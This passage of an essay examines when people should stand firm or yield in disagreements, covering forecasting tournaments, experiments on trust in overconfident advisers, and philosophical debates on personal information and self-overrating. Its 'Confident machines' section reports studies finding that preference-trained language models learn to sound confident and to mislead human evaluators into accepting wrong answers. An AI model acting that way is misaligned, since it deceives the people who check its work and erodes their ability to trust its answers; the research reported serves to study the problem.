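A forecaster can also move a long way when the evidence warrants it. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), Robert de Neufville withdrew his claim of a year earlier that AI couldn't compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. He works with a company that makes AI forecasters, so he has a stake in their success. But *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) supports his new view. A team of professional forecasters beat a team of AI systems by only 0.26 points per question, too little to rule out chance, down from a lead of about 20 points in the second quarter of 2025.

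### Did a good record justify holding firm?

The superforecasters among the sceptics earned their status on questions that mostly closed within months. If the dispute had been about whether a government would fall by the summer, they would have had a strong case for giving their own judgment extra weight. That record is much harder to apply to a question about 2100. In the 2022 tournament, people's short-term accuracy had almost no correlation with their views on long-term risks, so the accurate forecasters didn't clearly favour either side.

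Good calibration at ordinary probabilities is also little evidence that a forecast as low as 0.1% is accurate. Suppose someone gives a 0.1% chance to each of 481 unrelated events, and none of them happens. That is the likely result if she is right, but it would also happen about 9% of the time if the true chance of each event were 0.5%, five times her estimate. Few people have a record long enough to show that events they give a 0.1% chance happen about 0.1% of the time.

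The concerned experts had no better credentials on this point. They had no record of predicting catastrophes, and the experts who came closer on AI progress in the 2022 tournament still thought the actual results unlikely. Being right that AI will improve quickly also doesn't make someone right that it will kill everybody. On Elga's view, each side's confidence should depend on how likely it was to be right in a dispute of this kind, but neither side had similar past disputes from which to estimate that.

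The sceptics' one good defence is that they may have allowed for the experts' opinion before the project began, since the disagreement was already well known. If so, meeting the experts gave them little new information, and that they hardly changed their forecasts doesn't show that they ignored anyone.

But this defence requires 0.12% to be a reasonable forecast after allowing for the experts' opinion, and it is hard to see how it could be. Suppose a sceptic gives just a 5% chance that the concerned group is right and the risk is 20%. That alone contributes a full percentage point to her forecast, about eight times the sceptics' final figure. To stay at 0.12%, she must give the group no more than a 0.6% chance of being right, even if she thinks there is otherwise no risk at all. Being well calibrated about elections and wars three months ahead doesn't justify being more than 99% sure that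 the group is wrong about the next 77 years.

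## Why are overconfident advisers believed, and do they pay for being wrong?

In a forecasting tournament, someone who is 95% sure of a wrong answer loses more points than someone who is 60% sure of it. Doctors, consultants and colleagues at a meeting are rarely scored this way. Their listeners often don't know how accurate they have been in the past, and tend to decide whether to believe them by how sure they sound. Psychologists call this use of confidence as a sign of competence or accuracy the **confidence heuristic**.

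The heuristic is sensible if people sound surer when they know more and have no motive to exaggerate. Both were true in some early experiments, where advisers earned more when the people they advised got the right answer. But many professionals earn money when people buy or follow their advice, whether or not it is accurate. Van Zant (2021) points out that advisers have social aims as well as a wish to be right, so their advice can differ from what they privately think.

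### The appeal of the surer adviser

In *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, Price and Stone (2004) asked college students to compare two fictional financial advisers who had each estimated how likely several stocks were to rise. One adviser's estimates were moderate and reasonably well calibrated, while the other's were more extreme and overconfident. In all three experiments, the students tended to prefer the overconfident adviser.

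If a moderate adviser gives each of ten stocks a 70% chance of rising, an extreme adviser gives each 95%, and seven rise, both have got the direction right seven times. A client who only counts hits can't tell them apart. But the moderate adviser has a Brier score of 0.21 and the extreme one has 0.27, which is worse than saying "50%" every time. In the third experiment, the extreme adviser's confidence also led students to overrate how often he had got the direction right. Students who enjoyed hard thinking weren't protected from his appeal and seemed to like him more.

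Confidence can also raise people's status in a group. *A Status-Enhancement Account of Overconfidence* (Anderson, Brion, Moore and Kennedy, 2012) reports six studies. In the first three, people who overrated their own ability gained higher status, in both brief and longer-lasting groups. The fourth found that overconfident people behaved in ways that made them look competent, and the last two found that wanting status made people more overconfident.

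In those groups, though, people had little chance to find out how able anyone really was. In three studies reported in *When overconfidence is revealed to others*, Kennedy, Anderson and Moore (2013) found that group members still thought well of the overconfident person after learning of the overconfidence, although research on witnesses had suggested the opposite.

### Caught in an error

*Courtroom confidence backfires when a witness makes an error* (Jarrett, 2007) describes two experiments from *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues, 2007). In the first, 48 students read one of four versions of a trial transcript. The key witness was either certain or unsure, and in half the versions she got a detail wrong, saying that a campus thief had left the victim's room an hour and a half earlier than the victim said. The students found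 the certain witness more credible than the unsure one when she made no error, but less credible when she did.

In the second experiment, 103 people read conflicting accounts of a car accident from a confident witness and an uncertain one. They believed the confident witness until they learned that both witnesses had been wrong about what they were doing earlier that day. Then they believed the uncertain one.

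These are small experiments with written testimony, and the first had only about a dozen readers for each version. But the pattern makes sense. When a witness is wrong about something she said was certain, listeners have reason to discount her certainty elsewhere, which had made the rest of her testimony convincing. They have little reason to reconsider her other statements if she had said she wasn't sure about the one she got wrong.

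MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney conclude that people assume a speaker's confidence is a valid sign of accuracy until they see evidence about that speaker. People may have to learn to revise this assumption. In *Accuracy, Confidence, and Calibration*, adults distrusted informants whose confidence was a poor guide to whether they were right, but children aged five and six did not.

### When checking costs something

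The mock jurors got their evidence of error for free. In *Cheap talk and credibility*, Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013) tested what happens when such evidence is free, unavailable or expensive.

In their first study, 184 people, mostly students, estimated the weights of ten strangers from photographs of their heads and shoulders. After each estimate, they received advice from a fictional adviser who had supposedly seen full-length photographs, and could then revise it. Confident advisers claimed to be 95% sure on average, and unsure ones 30%. For the first five photographs, some advisers were right every time and the others wrong every time. Participants saw the correct weight after each of these. For the last five, all the advice was correct, but participants saw neither the adviser's confidence nor the correct weight.

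Participants rated advisers who had been confident and wrong as the least credible, at 2.23 against 2.84 for those who had been unsure and wrong. Among accurate advisers, the confident ones were rated higher, at 4.00 against 3.67. The researchers also measured influence, by how far people moved their own estimates toward the adviser's. Accurate advisers moved people 84% of the way and inaccurate ones 54%, and the adviser's confidence made no detectable difference. So confident advisers who were wrong got lower ratings than unsure advisers who were wrong just as often, but apparently lost no more influence.

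In the second study, 377 people did a shorter version of the task. Some learned after each photograph how accurate the adviser had been, some never learned, and some could pay to find out. The table shows how much confident and unsure advisers influenced each group.

| Feedback on the adviser's accuracy | Confident adviser | Unsure adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Free | 72% | 63% |
| None | 93% | 60% |
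| For sale | 77% | 54% |

The difference in the first row could be due to chance, but those in the other two rows probably aren't. The percentages may overstate how far people followed the advice, because the measure counts any change of estimate, even in the wrong direction. The 93% figure is especially striking because people usually give advice less weight than it deserves.

People who got no feedback were less cautious about advice than their ratings of advisers suggested. They rated confident, accurate advisers well below how people with free feedback rated them (3.54 against 4.41). Yet they moved their own estimates about as far towards those advisers' estimates as people who had seen the advisers proved right.

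Feedback cost one lottery ticket and a perfect estimate earned only two, so declining to buy it was often reasonable. It is harder to defend checking confident advisers less than unsure ones, yet 53% of participants with an unsure adviser bought feedback at least once, compared with only 35% of those with a confident one. Someone who plans to follow an adviser closely has more to lose if the adviser is wrong, and so has more reason to check. Among people who never bought feedback, confident advisers had about twice the influence of unsure ones (83% against 42%). Among those who did, there was no difference. Buyers selected themselves, so they may have been more careful to begin with, but the result fits the free-feedback condition, where confidence also lost most of its influence.

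An overconfident adviser therefore does best where nobody can check his advice. Where checking is possible but takes effort, his confidence makes people less likely to do it. This also harms his judgment, because he has no chance to learn from errors that nobody points out.

### Confidence that nobody can quote

*Is Overconfidence a Social Liability?* (Tenney, Meikle and colleagues, 2019) may explain why some overconfident people keep their standing after others discover how badly they did. The study compared confidence expressed in words with confidence shown in manner. According to The Ladders' *study reveals the trick to expressing confidence*, participants in one condition read text messages from possible partners for a task. They ranked the confident candidates highest at first, but ranked them lower after learning that confident and cautious candidates alike had performed poorly.

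Other participants watched the candidates on video. The confident ones spoke loudly and calmly and kept eye contact, while the others seemed anxious and distracted. These participants favored the confident candidates both before and after seeing the scores.

A likely reason is that results can contradict a statement but not a calm voice or upright posture. For example, someone who writes "I'll be in the top tenth" is shown to be wrong if she comes near the bottom. Listeners who want to hold overconfident advisers accountable for their mistakes should therefore ask them to state their confidence as a number, and record it. Forecasting tournaments do this, as do police officers who record a witness's confidence straight after a lineup.

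Competition made advisers more overconfident in *Competing to be certain (but wrong)* (Radzevick and Moore, 2011), where they competed to sell their estimates to other participants. Buyers preferred the more confident advisers. An adviser who thinks an outcome has a 70% chance therefore has a reason to say 90% if her rival does, even if she would rather neither of them exaggerated.

*Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* (Gaertig and Simmons, 2018) separated the adviser's confidence from the certainty of the advice in 11 studies with 4,806 participants. People preferred confident advisers, but they didn't judge advisers more harshly for giving a range of outcomes or a numerical probability. When they had to choose between two advisers, they were more likely to choose the one whose advice was uncertain. A forecaster can firmly say that there is a 70% chance of rain, but it seems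 to hurt her if she sounds unsure of that advice, for example by adding that she doesn't really know.

This doesn't contradict Price and Stone, because both advisers in their study gave probabilities, and one adviser's were more extreme. People may listen to an honest adviser who gives a probability but still prefer a rival who gives a higher one.

### How overconfidence spreads

Listeners may also become more confident in themselves around a confident person. *The social transmission of overconfidence* (Cheng, Anderson, Tenney and co-authors, 2021) tested this in six studies of overplacement (overrating one's own rank). The opposite result was possible, because people often become more submissive around a dominant person.

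The first study paired 104 students at random to guess strangers' personalities from photographs. Before working together, partners were no more alike in how much they overrated themselves than any two strangers. After 15 minutes together, their overconfidence correlated at 0.32. Having a partner who started out 10 points more overconfident made a student about 1.5 points more overconfident, a small effect. Partners might also have grown alike because they shared the same pleasant or frustrating session.

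The second study removed that possibility. Its 425 participants never met their partner. They saw only two of her supposed answers to a weight-guessing task, along with her estimated and actual percentile for each. Both answers were poor, at about the 25th percentile, but some participants saw that she had ranked herself near the 90th and others near the 27th. The participants then guessed some weights themselves and ranked their own guesses.

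People who saw the boastful partner overrated their own rank by 15 points on average. Those who saw the realistic one underrated theirs by 11, and those who saw no partner were about right. Seeing someone judge herself accurately made people too modest, because they copied her low opinion of herself even though it was true only of her.

The fourth study, with 248 participants, varied the partner's skill as well. The table shows how far people overrated themselves, in percentile points, after seeing each kind of partner.

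| | Partner did well (91st percentile) | Partner did badly (24th) |
|---|---|---|
| She placed herself near the 90th | 22.1 | 17.6 |
| She placed herself near the 27th | 6.5 | 6.4 |

Whether the partner's confidence was justified made no detectable difference. Participants could see that the boastful, unskilled partner overrated herself, and said she had influenced them less than the other partners had. They kept overrating themselves in later rounds when they no longer saw her answers.

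Participants may simply have given numbers close to the high or low ones they had just seen, as people often do with any number put in front of them. This could explain much of the second study's result, but it fits the other results less well. In the fifth study, the effect lasted for days and carried over to a word puzzle, although only about half of the participants came back for that part. In the sixth, people became more overconfident after seeing a member of their own group but not after seeing an outsider, whereas a number alone should have the same effect whoever supplies it.

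Cheng and colleagues suggest that overconfidence could spread widely through an organisation in this way. In their third study, they showed 255 new participants the real answers of people from the second study. Participants whose partner had seen the boaster ranked themselves 9 percentile points higher, relative to their actual performance, than those whose partner had seen the realist. The gap between the partners themselves had been 26 points, so about a third of the effect passed on. If the same fraction passed on at each further step, the gap would shrink to 3 points and then to 1. A single boaster's influence would soon fade, and a whole firm would become overconfident only if it had many boasters, or a few whom everyone watched.

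This is another reason for someone deciding whether to stand firm to question how confident she feels. Some of her confidence may come from the people she works with, and she can't easily correct for their influence, because people in these experiments didn't notice where their confidence came from.

### Winning without being right

An invented example illustrates an awkward consequence of the confidence heuristic for disputes. Omar and Lena answer the same 800 two-answer questions, and each is right 75% of the time. Lena always says she is 75% confident. Omar says "100%" on half the questions, where he is right 95% of the time, and "90%" on the other half, where he is right 55% of the time. Lena does equally well on both halves, and their errors are independent.

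| Omar says | Questions | Disagreements | Omar right | Lena right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 400 | 110 | 95 | 15 |
| 90% | 400 | 190 | 55 | 135 |
| Total | 800 | 300 | 150 | 150 |

Omar always sounds surer than Lena. A listener who believes the surer person will side with him in all 300 disagreements and be right in 150, no more often than by tossing a coin. A listener who knew both their records would side with Omar when he says "100%" and with Lena when Omar says "90%", and would be right 230 times. Omar's confidence helps show when he is likely to be right, but the first listener misses this by comparing it with Lena's confidence instead of with his own past.

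The experiments varied how sure advisers sounded, but not whether they gave way when someone disagreed. Still, a person who stays confident after a peer disagrees will sound surer than one who becomes less confident. If listeners trust people who sound surer, those who stand firm will win more arguments than they deserve to, whether or not they are right more often.

They may then misread their own track record, which they need to set their confidence as Elga recommends. Christensen's diners know who was right in their earlier disagreements, but at work many disputes end when somebody gives in, and nobody goes back to check who was right. If Omar remembers winning 300 arguments with Lena, he will think his judgment is far better than hers, even if each of them was right in half of those arguments.

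Exaggerated confidence is also a problem for conciliationists. Suppose Lena is 70% sure of one answer, and her opponent is privately 70% sure of the other. If both say so and average their views, they end at 50%. If he claims to be 95% sure and she believes him, the average leaves her only 37.5% confident in her own answer, so his exaggeration has moved her a further 12.5 points toward his. Under the equal weight view, she should weigh his judgment by how reliable he is, so she need not accept his 95% if he is often wrong when he claims to be that sure. But she can make that correction only if she knows his record.

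### Confident machines

Many people now take advice from language models, which can write as fluently when they are wrong as when they are right. In *What large language models know and what people think they know*, Steyvers and colleagues (2025) showed people a model's answers with its explanations and asked how likely each answer was to be correct. People overestimated the answers' accuracy. Longer explanations made them more confident, even when the extra length didn't make the answer more likely to be right.

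When the researchers changed the wording to express doubt where the model's own calculated probability was low, people made more accurate estimates and became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Those models are now well behind the best, but the finding is as much about readers as about models. Readers presumed that the model's confidence was a sign of accuracy, as mock jurors do with a witness, and adjusted when its wording gave them reason to.

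Developers may also unintentionally train language models to sound sure. In a common method, people choose which of two answers they prefer. A second system, called a reward model, learns to predict their choices, and the developers then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. If the people choosing use the confidence heuristic, the language model will learn to sound confident because confident answers score higher.

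Evidence supports both steps. *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou et al., 2024) examined human comparisons of this kind and found a bias against text that expressed uncertainty. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng et al., 2024) found that reward models gave higher scores to answers with high stated confidence, regardless of quality.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen and colleagues (2024) had people evaluate models' answers before and after the models were trained on human preferences, with only a few minutes for each answer. The training made the models no better at the tasks, but people accepted their wrong answers more often, by about 24 percentage points on questions about long texts and 18 on programming problems. Sounding confident was only one of several ways the models had become more persuasive. The evaluators were in much the same position as Sah's participants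 who had to pay for feedback, because checking an answer used up some of their limited time.

Models trained on human preferences are not necessarily overconfident. Developers also train models on problems with checkable answers, where pleasing a reader earns no reward. But if a right answer scores one point and a wrong answer scores none, a confident mistake scores the same as a hesitant one. A Brier score would penalise the confident mistake more, provided the model had to state a probability.

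## Does knowing yourself better than your opponent entitle you to stand firm?

Someone who disagrees with a peer usually knows things about herself that she doesn't know about the peer, such as whether she slept last night, has been drinking or means what she says. Philosophers call this **personal information**, and some of them think it can break the tie between two people who otherwise seem equally likely to be right.

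The best-known version of this idea is in Lackey's *A justificationist view of disagreement's epistemic significance* (2008). She argues that how much a peer's dissent matters depends on how confident a person justifiably is and on what that person knows about their own situation.

In one of Lackey's examples, she has lived in Chicago for fifteen years and often eats at My Thai, a restaurant on Michigan Avenue. Her neighbour Jack, who moved in the same weekend and also eats there, tells her it is on State Street. Until then, she trusted his knowledge of the city as much as her own. Lackey thinks she is entitled to stay as sure as she was. She knows that she isn't drunk or confused, but doesn't know this about Jack. So the most reasonable explanation is that something has gone wrong with him, and she can stop treating him as a peer on this question.

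An example with invented numbers shows why the view needs both high confidence and personal information. Suppose a woman and Jack are each asked which of two streets a favourite restaurant is on. On any given day, one person in a hundred is unfit to answer because they are drunk, exhausted or teasing, and they pick the wrong street half the time. Anyone else picks the wrong street once in a thousand times. If the woman has ruled out being unfit herself, she has a 0.1% chance of being wrong. Jack's chance is about 0.6%, because she can't rule out that he is unfit. If they disagree, and their errors are independent, she should be about 86% confident in her answer.

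If the question is instead mental arithmetic that fit people get wrong 5% of the time, her chance of being wrong is 5% and his is about 5.5%, so she should be only 52% confident. Knowing that she is sober hardly helps, because sober people often make this mistake too. Personal information is a good tie-breaker only where ordinary mistakes are rare, which is also where high confidence is justified. Even then, a fall in confidence from 99.9% to 86% is a clear drop, so on these figures Lackey would be wrong to say that no revision is needed.

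In *Disagreeing with Confidence*, Besong's condition for standing firm is *justified* confidence. Any confidence beyond what a person's justification supports plausibly gives her no ground for standing firm. If Nora feels 95% sure but has reason to be only 75% sure, the extra 20 points don't help justify her standing firm. Besong also suggests that someone who hesitates over a well-supported belief may be less justified in holding it, because her own doubt counts against it.

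### Tom Grabit's twin

Besong's main objection is that Lackey's view makes people dogmatic. Almost everyone knows more about her own state of mind than about her opponent's. So if justified confidence and personal information together always entitle someone to stand firm, a disagreement can almost never oblige her to give up a highly justified belief.

Besong adapts a case from the philosophers Lehrer and Paxson. Keith sees a man hide a library book under his coat and recognises him as Tom Grabit, a student he has often taught. He calls out Tom's name and the man runs. Keith's colleague Terence, who has also taught Tom, says it can't have been him. Tom had told Terence that he would be at a conference thousands of miles away and that he has an identical twin, John. Keith had good reason to be very confident, and he knows more about his own alertness than about Terence's. On Besong's reading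 of Lackey, Keith may therefore stay just as sure that he saw Tom, which seems plainly unreasonable.

A defender of Lackey's account could reply that Keith should yield because of the news about the twin, not because of the disagreement. Besong answers that Lackey means her account to cover ordinary disputes, in which people often have different evidence, so she can't set this case aside. And if Keith is entitled to conclude that something is wrong with Terence, he can also discount what Terence tells him about the twin.

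Besong considers a repair that makes people give way too easily. Under it, a person loses her protection if her opponent's evidence would undermine her belief if it were true. Suppose two friends split a bill and both check their sums on calculators. One gets $12 again and the other gets $15 again. If the second friend used his calculator correctly, the first is wrong, so under the repaired rule she must suspend judgment. Lackey and most other philosophers think she may stand firm.

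A better fix may be to ask which mistakes the personal information rules out. Keith's sobriety is a good reason to doubt that he was hallucinating, but not to doubt that he saw John, because an identical twin fools sober people as easily as drunk ones.

Michael Bergmann defends a weaker view that allows for this. As Besong reports it, disagreement defeats a person's belief if she doubts, or ought to doubt, that she is more trustworthy than her opponent on this occasion. Keith ought to doubt this once he hears about the twin, but Lackey needn't in the restaurant case. Besong finds this view more plausible but incomplete, since Bergmann doesn't say when a person ought to doubt herself. If she needn't doubt herself as long as she still seems right to herself, every dogmatist may stand firm. If she needs a better reason, Bergmann would have to say whether her original reasoning counts as one.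 If it does, the view again permits dogmatism. If it doesn't, the view may contain little that a conciliationist would reject.

### Overrating oneself and knowing it

Whether someone should doubt herself depends partly on how well people generally judge themselves. In a 1977 survey by Cross, 94% of college teachers said they did above-average work. This is an example of the **better-than-average effect**, people's tendency to rate themselves above the average person.

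The figure doesn't prove that many of those teachers were mistaken. A few very bad teachers can lower the average enough that most teachers are above it, and teachers may have different ideas of good teaching. But in a 2020 meta-analysis of studies covering close to a million people, Zell and colleagues found the better-than-average effect throughout, more strongly for personality traits than for abilities. This makes it riskier to rely on your own fairness in an argument than on your skill at dividing bills, since fair-mindedness is more like a trait than an ability.

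In *On overrating oneself... and knowing it* (2003, published in a journal in 2005), Elga, who later defended the equal weight view, considered what such findings required of him. He began with his friend Daria, who believed in astrology. She agreed that he had shown her strong evidence against it and that she had nothing comparable in its favor, but she went on believing in it just as much because it made her happy. Elga thought she was breaking a basic rule of rationality, that one's beliefs shouldn't go against what one reasonably thinks the evidence supports.

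Then he noticed that he was doing the same. He accepted that most people overrate themselves and had no reason to think he was an exception, but his everyday opinion of himself didn't change. If he had learned that people overestimate how long they spend in lifts, he would have easily lowered his own estimate.

Elga considers three excuses and rejects them all. One is that the evidence is merely statistical and doesn't show that he is wrong about any particular ability. He compares his situation to that of a pilot who learns in mid-flight that altimeters tend to read too high. Nobody has tested the altimeter in this plane, but if the pilot has been relying on it, he should conclude that he is probably lower than he thought.

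Another excuse is that people rate themselves by standards that suit them. A cautious driver may think that caution makes a good driver, and a fast one may value decisiveness, so both can call themselves excellent. Elga agrees that this explains some of the results. But people also overestimate how quickly they will recover from illness, and they can't choose a flattering standard for that.

Elga points out that managers and professors overrate themselves, as students do. This undercuts the last excuse, that the studies don't apply to professional philosophers because they used students. He suspects that philosophers may be especially vulnerable, since one of the most persistent illusions is that your own views come from weighing the evidence objectively, more than other people's do.

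Elga wavers between two opinions of himself. He lowers his opinion when he sits in his office thinking about the research, but his old opinion returns when he gives a lecture or plays basketball and stops thinking about it. He admits that this isn't perfectly reasonable, but he thinks it is better than Daria's position because he corrects himself whenever someone draws his attention to the problem.

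This modest defence offers little help in a dispute. People argue in the state that Elga calls non-reflective, thinking about the subject and not about the psychology of self-assessment, so they would make the correction only if somebody reminded them.

Elga may adjust when reminded that people tend to overrate themselves, but such reminders often fail. He cites a 2002 study by Pronin, Lin and Ross, who told participants about this tendency. The participants accepted that other people's self-ratings were inflated, but insisted that their own had been realistic or even "overly modest".

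### The bias blind spot

Psychologists call this tendency to see bias in others more readily than in oneself the **bias blind spot**. Ballantyne (2015), in *Debunking Biased Thinkers (Including Ourselves)*, traces it to three causes, including the wish to think well of oneself and the assumption that one sees things as they are. That assumption seems to imply that a well-informed person who disagrees must be biased. In a 2005 study, students who opposed the US president's decision to invade Iraq thought him more biased by self-interest than supporters did.

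The third cause matters most for personal information. People judge others by what they do, but judge themselves by looking inward for signs of bias. They rarely find any, because most biases work unconsciously. A person who remembers trying hard to be fair may take this as evidence that she succeeded.

Pronin and Kugler tested whether people would judge others more kindly if they knew what those others were thinking. They gave observers other people's own accounts of their thoughts. Most observers believed the accounts were faithful, but still thought those people were more biased than the people thought themselves. Machuca (2024), in his book *Disagreement*, takes this to show that people not only have more introspective evidence about themselves, but also give it more weight than they give anyone else's.

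Intelligence doesn't seem to help people see their own biases. Machuca cites 2012 research in which people with higher cognitive ability had, if anything, a larger blind spot. In a later study, forensic psychologists thought they were less vulnerable to bias than their colleagues and that introspection was a good way to detect it.

### What survives?

These findings cast more doubt on some kinds of personal information than on others. "I'm not joking" is about as reliable as such claims get, because people know when they are teasing a friend. "I haven't had a drink" and "I slept well" are fairly reliable too, because they report events that a person would normally remember, and it isn't especially hard to admit to sleeping badly. "I did the sum twice and then used a calculator" describes actions that another person could have watched.

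"I weighed this fairly" is different, because to know it is true she would have to observe how her opinion formed, which introspection does badly. She also has a motive to believe it. Even a sincere "I made a special effort to be fair" is weak support. Frantz and Janoff-Bulman encouraged participants to be fair when judging a conflict in which they liked one side better. The participants thought harder, but used the extra effort to defend that side.

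The claim "I know what my reasons were" is similarly doubtful. Machuca describes studies in which candidates' faces, or the building where people voted, influenced voters without their realising it. People in such studies gave other reasons for their choice and believed them.

People's knowledge of their bodies isn't always more reliable than their knowledge of their minds, though. Ballantyne borrows another of Elga's examples, a pilot flying so high that she may be short of oxygen. Lack of oxygen impairs reasoning, but the person still feels clear-headed. The physiologist J. S. Haldane and his colleagues learned this by sitting in a steel chamber while a pump removed the air. In one test, the two men inside turned blue and could hardly stand, so onlookers raised the pressure, and one of the men wrote an indignant note about whoever had done it.

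Personal information can break a tie only if it comes from a source that the suspected fault would not affect. A pilot who may be short of oxygen learns a lot from a working oxygen gauge but very little from feeling fine. Similarly, if a person may be tired, the fact that she went to bed at ten is better evidence of her alertness than her feeling sharp, because tiredness can distort how she feels but can't change when she went to bed.

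Lackey's view therefore holds up fairly well for everyday disagreements, such as those about restaurants or friends at the dining table. Mistakes about such things usually come from drink, confusion or a joke, and people can often rule these out in their own case. Disputes about politics and philosophy seldom arise from lack of sleep. Bias and bad judgment are more likely causes, and what people know about themselves is a poor guide to whether they have either.

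### Machuca's four objections

Machuca thinks personal information fails in many more cases than this. The abstract of his *Personal Information as Symmetry Breaker in Disagreements* (2021) lists four problems with it.

**Both sides can appeal to self-knowledge.** Jack also knows that he is sober and doesn't know whether Lackey is. If he tells her so and she fully believes him, she loses her advantage, and her confidence in the earlier calculation falls from 86% to 50%. She can keep some of that advantage if she isn't sure he is telling the truth, or if drunk people tend to think they are sober. But Machuca asks why she should suspect only Jack. People with delusions or false memories don't notice them, and she could be one of those people.

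Lackey replies with a case in which her roommate denies that a friend is sitting at their table, because someone has secretly given him a drug that makes him hallucinate. From his own point of view he is as reasonable as she is, but his belief comes from a hallucination and hers from seeing the friend, so their beliefs are not equally justified. Machuca objects that this reply helps only an observer who already knows who was drugged. The right-reasons view has the same difficulty, since neither person can tell which of them it favours.

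**People can be wrong about their own experience.** Machuca draws on the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, who argues that people don't even reliably know whether they dream in colour. This seems the weakest of the four objections, at least against Lackey's examples, because someone can be unsure whether she dreams in colour and still know that she isn't joking about a restaurant.

One objection to standing firm is that distorting influences may have produced the belief. The research on bias and invented reasons supports this objection in particular, which is strong when people care about the answer. False memories extend it to some ordinary disputes. Two eyewitnesses can't settle a disagreement by each noting that her memory works normally, because people with normal memories sometimes remember things that never happened.

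**She knows too little about her opponent.** Lackey treats ignorance about Jack as a reason to suspect him. Machuca replies that in real disputes people rarely know how good their opponent's evidence is, how reliable he is in general or how well he is thinking now. He argues that this ignorance is a reason for doubt even if they know themselves perfectly. He has a good point, because what she doesn't know may count in Jack's favour. Jack may be drunk, but he may also have walked past the restaurant ten minutes ago. The earlier calculation allowed only for things that would make him less reliable.

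A partly effective self-check supports a position between Lackey's and Machuca's. If the woman in the calculation notices only half the times she is unfit to answer, her confidence after the disagreement should be about 63% instead of 86%. She still has a small advantage. Machuca's arguments are good reasons to expect the lower figure, but not to expect 50% every time.

Kelly also resists the sceptical conclusion. Machuca reports Kelly's point that the research doesn't show that everyone is equally biased, or equally bad at telling who is biased. On Kelly's view, some people judge the original question better than others, and they will often be right when they call their opponents biased. Machuca answers that we have no principled way to identify those people.

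Kelly is right that the experiments establish only an average tendency to overlook one's own bias, which is compatible with large differences between people. But someone who wants to rely on such a difference needs a reason to think it favours her. Finding her own view convincing isn't enough, because her opponent finds his convincing too.

### Calling the other side biased

People also use self-knowledge to attack their opponents. Ballantyne calls this debunking, and notes that philosophers on both sides of the disagreement debate allow it. Even Christensen, a conciliationist, lets a person discount a peer if she has independent reason to think him biased. Suppose she hears two school musicians and thinks Kirsten played much better than Aksel. The man beside her prefers Aksel, but she then learns that he is Aksel's father. She may discount his opinion, because fathers are generally poor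 judges of their children's playing.

Ballantyne accepts easy cases like this one. He objects to the common argument that one of us must be biased and it isn't me, so it must be you. The philosopher Richard Fumerton comes close to making this argument in print. He thinks he has "more self-knowledge than a great many other academics" and can therefore partly discount disagreement from respected colleagues. Ballantyne replies that people with a bias blind spot would think the same. Fumerton may be right about himself, but like the pilot who needs a gauge, he needs a reason that doesn't come from introspection.

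Pointing to a specific cause of bias in the opponent, such as money or family loyalty, is a better method, but the same cause may apply to the accuser. People also sometimes expect others to be more biased than they are, and tend to explain behaviour by character when circumstances would explain it better. They also don't look hard for things that might cancel the bias. For example, Aksel's father might be a professional judge of school music contests, trained to avoid favouritism.

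Ballantyne concludes that people who know about this research should discount their opponents less often, and so should hold many of their controversial views less confidently. This applies to conciliationists too. Elga, for example, said that people needn't suspend judgment about abortion because they rarely count their opponents as peers on it. If they discount their opponents partly because the other side seems biased, they are less entitled to stand firm than he assumed.

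### Should you yield more than halfway?

If people overrate themselves, someone who looks like a peer may be a better judge than they are. Wiland argues from this in *Peer Disagreement and the Dunning-Kruger Effect* (2016) that even the equal weight view often requires too little deference. He says a person should, surprisingly often, be at least slightly confident that her peer is right and she is wrong.

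Suppose Iris thinks she and Hugo are each right 80% of the time on a set of two-answer questions. She is correct about him, but she is actually right only 70% of the time. If their errors are independent, then over 1,000 questions he contradicts 140 of her right answers and 240 of her wrong ones, so when they disagree she should be about 37% confident in her answer.

If she overrates herself by any amount, the figure falls below 50%. If she overrates herself by 5 points, it is 43%. It should also be 43% if there is an even chance that she overrates herself by 10 points or not at all, so the argument applies even if she isn't certain that she is biased. It also doesn't depend on the contested Dunning-Kruger effect.

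But it does require Iris to overrate herself *relative to Hugo*. Suppose she thinks the questions are easier than they are, and overrates them both by 10 points. Then each is actually right 70% of the time, and she should lower her confidence to 50% and no further. Research in which people compare themselves with the average person doesn't settle whether she overrates herself relative to Hugo. She has singled him out as someone as good as herself, so she may overrate him too.

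Defenders of the equal weight view can accept this calculation. On Elga's version, Iris's confidence that she is right should match the chance she would have given beforehand to being right in such a dispute. If she knows that she overrates herself, that chance was 37% all along, and Hugo was never her peer. Wiland's argument then changes whom she should count as a peer without changing the equal weight view.

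They can also point out that Hugo has an opinion about Iris. If he counts her as his equal, and he is as prone to overrate himself as she is, his opinion suggests that she is the better judge, while hers suggests that he is. The two cancel out, so each should be 50% confident in their own answer. If both instead yielded more than halfway, each would come to favour the other's answer, and they would still disagree. Wiland's advice therefore fits best where the respect isn't mutual, or where one person doesn't know what the other thinks of her.

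The argument is weaker for hard questions, because people may overrate others on them even more than they overrate themselves, as Moore and Healy's students did. Suppose Iris thinks that she and Hugo are each right 70% of the time on hard questions, when she is really right 65% of the time and he is right 55%. When they disagree, she should be about 60% confident in her own answer, so moving even halfway toward Hugo's view would be too far.

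This doesn't mean that people should yield less over every hard question. The students placed themselves too low because they could tell that they were doing badly. People arguing about politics and morality often don't have that sign, because many of the questions are hard to answer correctly but don't feel hard. People may also be modest about their knowledge of economics and still think themselves fairer than their opponents. Wiland's correction is most plausible in disputes where the answer seems obvious and each side blames the other's disagreement on bias.

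Iris and Hugo would learn more from a count of their past disagreements, if they had kept one, than from the average error in either direction. The count would already include the effects of her vanity, his vanity and the difficulty of the questions.

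## What should a believer do who knows that her confidence runs too high?

Suppose Nora has kept count and finds that she has been right 75% of the time when she felt 95% sure. She now feels 95% sure of a new answer. Some philosophers think that whether she should lower her confidence to 75% depends on whether she has misjudged this particular question.

Much of their argument concerns Elga's example of a pilot who may be short of oxygen. In the version in Schoenfield's *A Dilemma for Calibrationism* (2014), she is flying to Hawaii and calculates that she has enough fuel. Ground control then warns her that pilots at her altitude get such calculations right only half the time. If her calculation was in fact correct, how confident should she now be that she has enough fuel?

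### Following the evidence, whatever one's record

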